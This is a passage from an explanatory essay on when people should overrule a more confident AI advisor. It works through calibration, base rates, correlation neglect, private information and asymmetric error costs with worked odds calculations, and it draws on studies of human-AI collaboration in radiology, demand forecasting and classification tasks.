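Now suppose that the person's 60% answers are actually right 80% of the time, and the AI's 90% answers only 75% of the time. Her odds of being right are then 4 to 3, or 57%, so she should keep her answer. Neither error alone would be enough to justify that. If only her figure were wrong, her chance of being right would be 31%, and if only the AI's were wrong, it would be 33%.

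To decide when to overrule a more confident AI, a person has to know both her own record and the AI's, and people often don't notice an AI's miscalibration on their own. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident.

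| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice, and their final results were no better. They had come to trust the AI's answers less, although it was as accurate as before. The useful response would have been to replace the displayed figure with the AI's actual record, for example by reading "80%" as 70%, and then to compare that with their own chance of being right. (A person's own record can go out of date too, if her confidence drifts towards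 the AI's.)

### When one answer is much more common

Suppose B is the right answer in 90% of all cases. An AI that answers B with 90% confidence then adds nothing to the base rate. If the person has already taken the base rate into account and still answers A with 60% confidence, she must have seen strong evidence for A.

Multiplying the two parties' odds would count the base rate twice, because both figures already include it. The remedy is to divide by it once:

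$$\text{odds of A} = \frac{\text{her odds of A}\times\text{the AI's odds of A}}{\text{base-rate odds of A}} = \frac{1.5 \times 1/9}{1/9} = 1.5$$

Her answer has a 60% chance of being right, as she said, so she should keep it. But if she reached 60% from the details of the case alone, as though A and B were equally common, her figure doesn't include the base rate, which therefore doesn't need to be divided out. The odds that she is right are then 1 to 6 again, and she should switch.

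The same stated confidence can justify either following the AI or overruling it, depending on how a person arrived at that confidence. Asking people how confident they are doesn't reveal this, but an experimenter or employer could at least tell everyone the base rate before they answer.

Base rates also matter in the income task. Suppose that a quarter of the people in the profiles earn over $50,000, and that the participant has allowed for this. When she says "over" at 65% and the AI says "under" at 85%, the chance that she is right rises from 25% to almost 50%. The AI's 85% is only a little above the 75% it could get by always answering "under", while her 65% is far above the 25% base rate for "over".

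The calculation requires her confidence to be calibrated separately for each option. If the answers she gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time overall, but much less often when she chooses the rarer option, the calculation overestimates her accuracy when she chooses that option.

### When both parties use the same evidence

Besides the base rate, the person and the AI may both have already counted other shared information, such as the same test result or documents. If the rest of their evidence is independent, the formula still works, with the denominator representing everything they share. The table shows the person's chance of being right when she says A with 60% confidence, the AI says B with 90% confidence, and the two answers are equally common.

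| What the shared evidence supports by itself | Chance that she is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing (they share no evidence) | 14% |
| B, at 80% | 40% |
| B, at 90% (she has everything the AI has, and more) | 60% |
| A, at 60% (the AI has everything she has, and more) | 10% |

Suppose a doctor has read a test result and examined the patient, while the AI has only the test result. Based on the test alone, the AI gives diagnosis B a 90% chance. Based on the test and the examination, the doctor gives diagnosis A a 60% chance. If she has weighed both properly, she should overrule the AI, because her estimate already accounts for the test. If she instead treats the AI as a second, independent opinion, she will calculate a 14% chance for A and switch to B. Her chance of being right in such cases will then be 40%, compared with 60% without the AI.

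This mistake is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can cause an informative AI to make people's decisions worse. More evidence could never hurt someone who combined it perfectly, since she could ignore whatever was redundant.

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues found correlation neglect among professional radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment that Martin later reanalysed. In one part of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026). The conditions varied whether the radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

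*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), in its review of the study, reports that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), attributes this to the radiologists putting too little weight on the AI's information compared with their own and not accounting for the correlation between the two.

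Underweighting the AI makes a radiologist keep her answer too often, but neglecting the correlation makes her give it up too often when the shared evidence favours the AI's answer. The average effect can therefore be near zero even if radiologists make many unjustified overrides and miss many justified ones.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Fügener and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the AI handed people the photographs it was unsure about. Dividing cases this way prevents people from combining evidence badly, but it also means that nobody overrules the AI on the cases assigned to it, even if a radiologist would have noticed something it missed.

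### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

Private information is the most familiar reason for overruling a machine. Suppose the AI says "under $50,000" at 85%, and the participant happens to know that the man has just bought a second home. If this is ten times as common among people who earn over $50,000 as among those who earn less, and otherwise unrelated to the attributes in the profile, the odds of "over" are

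$$\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times 10 \approx 1.8$$

She should answer "over" with about 64% confidence. The AI shows much higher confidence in the opposite answer, but her 64% is based on the AI's evidence as well as her own.

By the same calculation, a private fact can overturn an AI at 85% only if the fact is at least 5.7 times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The ratio is nine for an AI at 90% and 99 for one at 99%. A vague sense that this case is different won't often meet that standard.

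In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Management Science, 2026), Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether people adjust an algorithm's predictions only when they have information it lacks. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's prediction for each. They tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they knew anything useful. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

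Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a manager predicts 140 for both. She knows that a promotion, which the algorithm has no data on, will add 40 units to sales of the first product. For the second, she has only a hunch. If she averages her predictions with the algorithm's, she gets 120 for both, when she should have said 140 for the first and 100 for the second. By giving the algorithm the same weight both times, she over-relies on it for the first product and under-relies on it for the second. Changing her general level of confidence would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

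Showing people which features the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, presumably because they could see what information it lacked. In a further experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to change the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information, instead of averaging it with their own prediction, and this cut the error by 34%. Both remedies direct people to consider what relevant information they have that the algorithm lacks, which they may find easier to judge accurately than how sure they are.

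Overruling an algorithm because it lacks a relevant fact works best if people can list the algorithm's inputs. With a large language model, a user may not know whether the answer already takes the fact into account. She could often tell the model the fact and see whether its answer changes, but a change might also mean that the model is deferring to her.

### When a calibrated figure misleads at one level of confidence

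Even a calibrated AI's confidence figure can mislead when a particular person disagrees with it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's 2023 theorem concerns this problem, which they also looked for in data from Vodrahalli and colleagues. Alignment was violated whenever an outcome became less likely even though the participants' confidence in it and the confidence expressed in the advice were both higher.

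The city photographs had only one violation, and the income task had the most. In the worst income comparison, the outcome was about 30 percentage points less likely in the group where both parties were more confident. People's answers after seeing the advice were better than the advice alone only for the cities. On incomes, the participants' score was 77.3% before the advice and 79.9% after it, and the advice alone scored 80.0%. (The score is the probability that confidence in "over" is higher for a randomly chosen high earner than for a randomly chosen low earner.)

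The four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, so they can't establish that alignment made the difference. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) therefore ran an experiment that controlled alignment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people, 302 of them only to supply data for recalibrating the AI.

In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a randomly drawn card would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise their guess. The AI was calibrated by design. For each probability it gave, half the piles contained somewhat more red cards than that probability implied and half contained somewhat fewer. The AI's probability was about as informative as seeing 13 cards, so participants, who saw 21, had more information about each pile than the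 AI did.

The groups saw different samples of cards. One group saw a fair sample, and a second saw one that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure. A third group's sample was biased the other way, so when a pile had more red cards than the AI's figure implied, participants tended to see too few red ones. In this group, a participant's disagreement with the AI was a poor reason to overrule it.

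When participants' first guess wasn't the best one for the pile, the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the third group. The third group's AI had the lowest calibration error (0.036, against 0.055 and 0.090), so calibration can't explain the difference.

However, the third group also saw more misleading cards, which weakens this comparison. Comparing only rounds with a poor first guess reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same kind of cards as the third, but with the AI's figure recalibrated separately at each level of people's confidence. Its members chose the best guess about two percentage points more often, both when their first guess had been right (strong evidence) and when it had been wrong (weak evidence). Alignment therefore seems to matter, but the recalibration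 that a designer could carry out in practice had only a small effect.

### When one mistake costs more

The derivation assumed that wrongly choosing A is as bad as wrongly choosing B. Medicine is full of exceptions. Suppose that missing a disease costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Leaving her untested has an expected cost of 10*p*, and testing her has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Testing is better if

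$$10p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%$$

If the doctor diagnoses disease with 60% confidence and the AI predicts "healthy" with 90% confidence, the first calculation gives a 14.3% chance of disease. That is enough to justify testing, which has an expected loss of 0.86, compared with 1.43 for not testing. The doctor should overrule the AI even though it is six times as likely as she is to be right.

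If missing the disease and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the doctor should defer to the AI as soon as its confidence in "healthy" exceeds her 60%. If missing the disease is ten times as bad, she should defer only when the AI's confidence exceeds about 94%. At that ratio, the patient should have the test even if the doctor and the AI both say "healthy" at 70%, because the chance of disease is still 16% if their errors are independent.

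The same reasoning can favour doing less. If unnecessary surgery were ten times as bad as a delay, a surgeon should operate only if the chance of disease is above 91%. An AI's 90% confidence in disease would fall short of that, so a surgeon who is 60% confident the patient is healthy would be right to wait.

Someone who applies these thresholds has to know whether the AI's advice already accounts for how harmful each kind of error is. If the AI recommends a test whenever the chance of disease is above 9.1%, "healthy" means that the chance is 9.1% or less, not just below 50%, and adjusting for those harms again would lead to too many tests. Showing the doctor the probability of disease and letting them choose the threshold avoids this confusion.

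*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* gives a general version of the threshold. If the person's and the AI's confidence are perfectly aligned, the best policy has a single cut-off in the AI's confidence for each level of the person's confidence. Each cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error would be. This makes it easier to learn when to overrule the AI. With four levels of human confidence and 12 of AI confidence, a person has to find only four cut-offs instead of learning what to do in each of 48 combinations.

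*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* tested learning algorithms on data from Vodrahalli and colleagues and from the card game. An algorithm that assumed alignment could do better than one that didn't, even where alignment was imperfect. But the learner needs to find out the right answer whatever she decided. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory result arrives will learn whether the patient needed them, but one who sends a patient home untested may never hear what was wrong.

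### Do people recognise a justified override?

A person is justified in overruling the AI if her answer was more likely to be right given what she knew, but most experiments can only record whether people kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on half the puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. When people had the right answer and the AI gave wrong advice, the ratio of answers they gave up to answers they kept was 0.46 if the advice was labelled high confidence and 0.14 if it was labelled low.

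Wrong advice did more damage when the AI was confident, but people who had started with the right answer still kept it more often than they gave it up. Participants had more trouble with right advice given with low confidence. When they had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, an index of staying wrong relative to correcting the answer was about 6 if the AI had low confidence and 0.5 if it had high confidence.

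Fregosi and colleagues report that calibrated confidence raised accuracy by 20 points and miscalibrated confidence by only two. However, they call confidence "calibrated" when it matches the correctness of a single answer, and even a perfectly calibrated AI's answers don't always meet that standard. The difference mainly shows that people follow confident advice, which helps them when the advice is right. The analysis also doesn't separate cases by the participant's own confidence, so it can't show whether people resisted the AI when they had the best reasons to.

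Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but not reliably. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

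People may also recognise that they should overrule an AI and still not do it. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) reports interviews with clinicians about an AI that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Some worried that junior colleagues wouldn't be confident or brave enough to contradict it, even if a human officially had the final say. They were describing what they expected rather than what they had seen, but their concerns suggest a cause that calibration training wouldn't address. A junior doctor who is fairly sure the AI is wrong may still find it safer to agree, because she would be personally accountable for a mistaken override.

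### Less room as the AI improves

As an AI gets more accurate, justified overrides decline much faster than disagreements. The table assumes that the person is right 70% of the time on two-option questions and that their errors are independent of the AI's.

| AI accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Person right | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 420 | 210 | 50% |
| 80% | 380 | 140 | 37% |
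| 90% | 340 | 70 | 21% |
| 95% | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| 99% | 304 | 7 | 2% |

If the AI is right 99% of the time, she still disagrees with it in about 300 cases, but she is right in only seven of them. For the pair to be more accurate than the AI alone, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Suppose she overrules it 20 times, including all seven cases where she is right. The other 13 turn right answers into wrong ones, so the pair's accuracy is 98.4%, below the AI's 99%. If she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, she can correct fewer than seven errors.

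Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a model in which people neglect correlation. The effect of improving the AI depends on the overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows.

| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
| Intermediate | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
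| High | Person alone is best | AI alone is best | AI alone is best |

In all three rows, the AI eventually does better alone if people don't get better at using it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives exact boundaries of this kind for classification tasks. These results are theoretical, and using them in practice requires measuring the overlap. The person may still have something to contribute beyond these boundaries. Someone who combined both sources perfectly would do at least as well as the AI, however accurate it was, and better if she sometimes had decisive information that it lacked. In the model, the AI overtakes the pair because the person's mistakes in combining the evidence eventually do more harm than her information does good.

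How much room remains for overruling the AI also depends on why it improved. If it got better at interpreting the same X-rays, the radiologist loses her advantage in reading them, but she still has information from the patient that the AI lacks. If the AI also receives the patient's history and the radiologist's notes from the conversation, it gains some of the information that only she had.

Accuracy isn't the only property of the AI that matters here. An AI that is clearly less confident when it is wrong shows people where to overrule it. Li and Steyvers derive a formula for how accurate a pair can be when a calibrated person is equally sure of every answer and a statistical rule picks the party more likely to be right. The table applies it to a person who is right 70% of the time and two invented AI systems. (For discrimination, 50% is chance.)

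| | AI alone | Discrimination | With the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 75% | 85% | 83% |
| Second AI | 80% | 65% | 81% |

The less accurate AI is the better partner because its low confidence identifies the cases where the person's answer should be used. Li and Steyvers also found cases where a less accurate AI was the better partner when they combined people's answers to noisy images with those of 20 versions of image-recognition systems. Results also improved when people's confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. But a computer chose between the answers each time, using the actual accuracy of both the person and the AI at each level of confidence, and people who have to choose for themselves seldom have those records.
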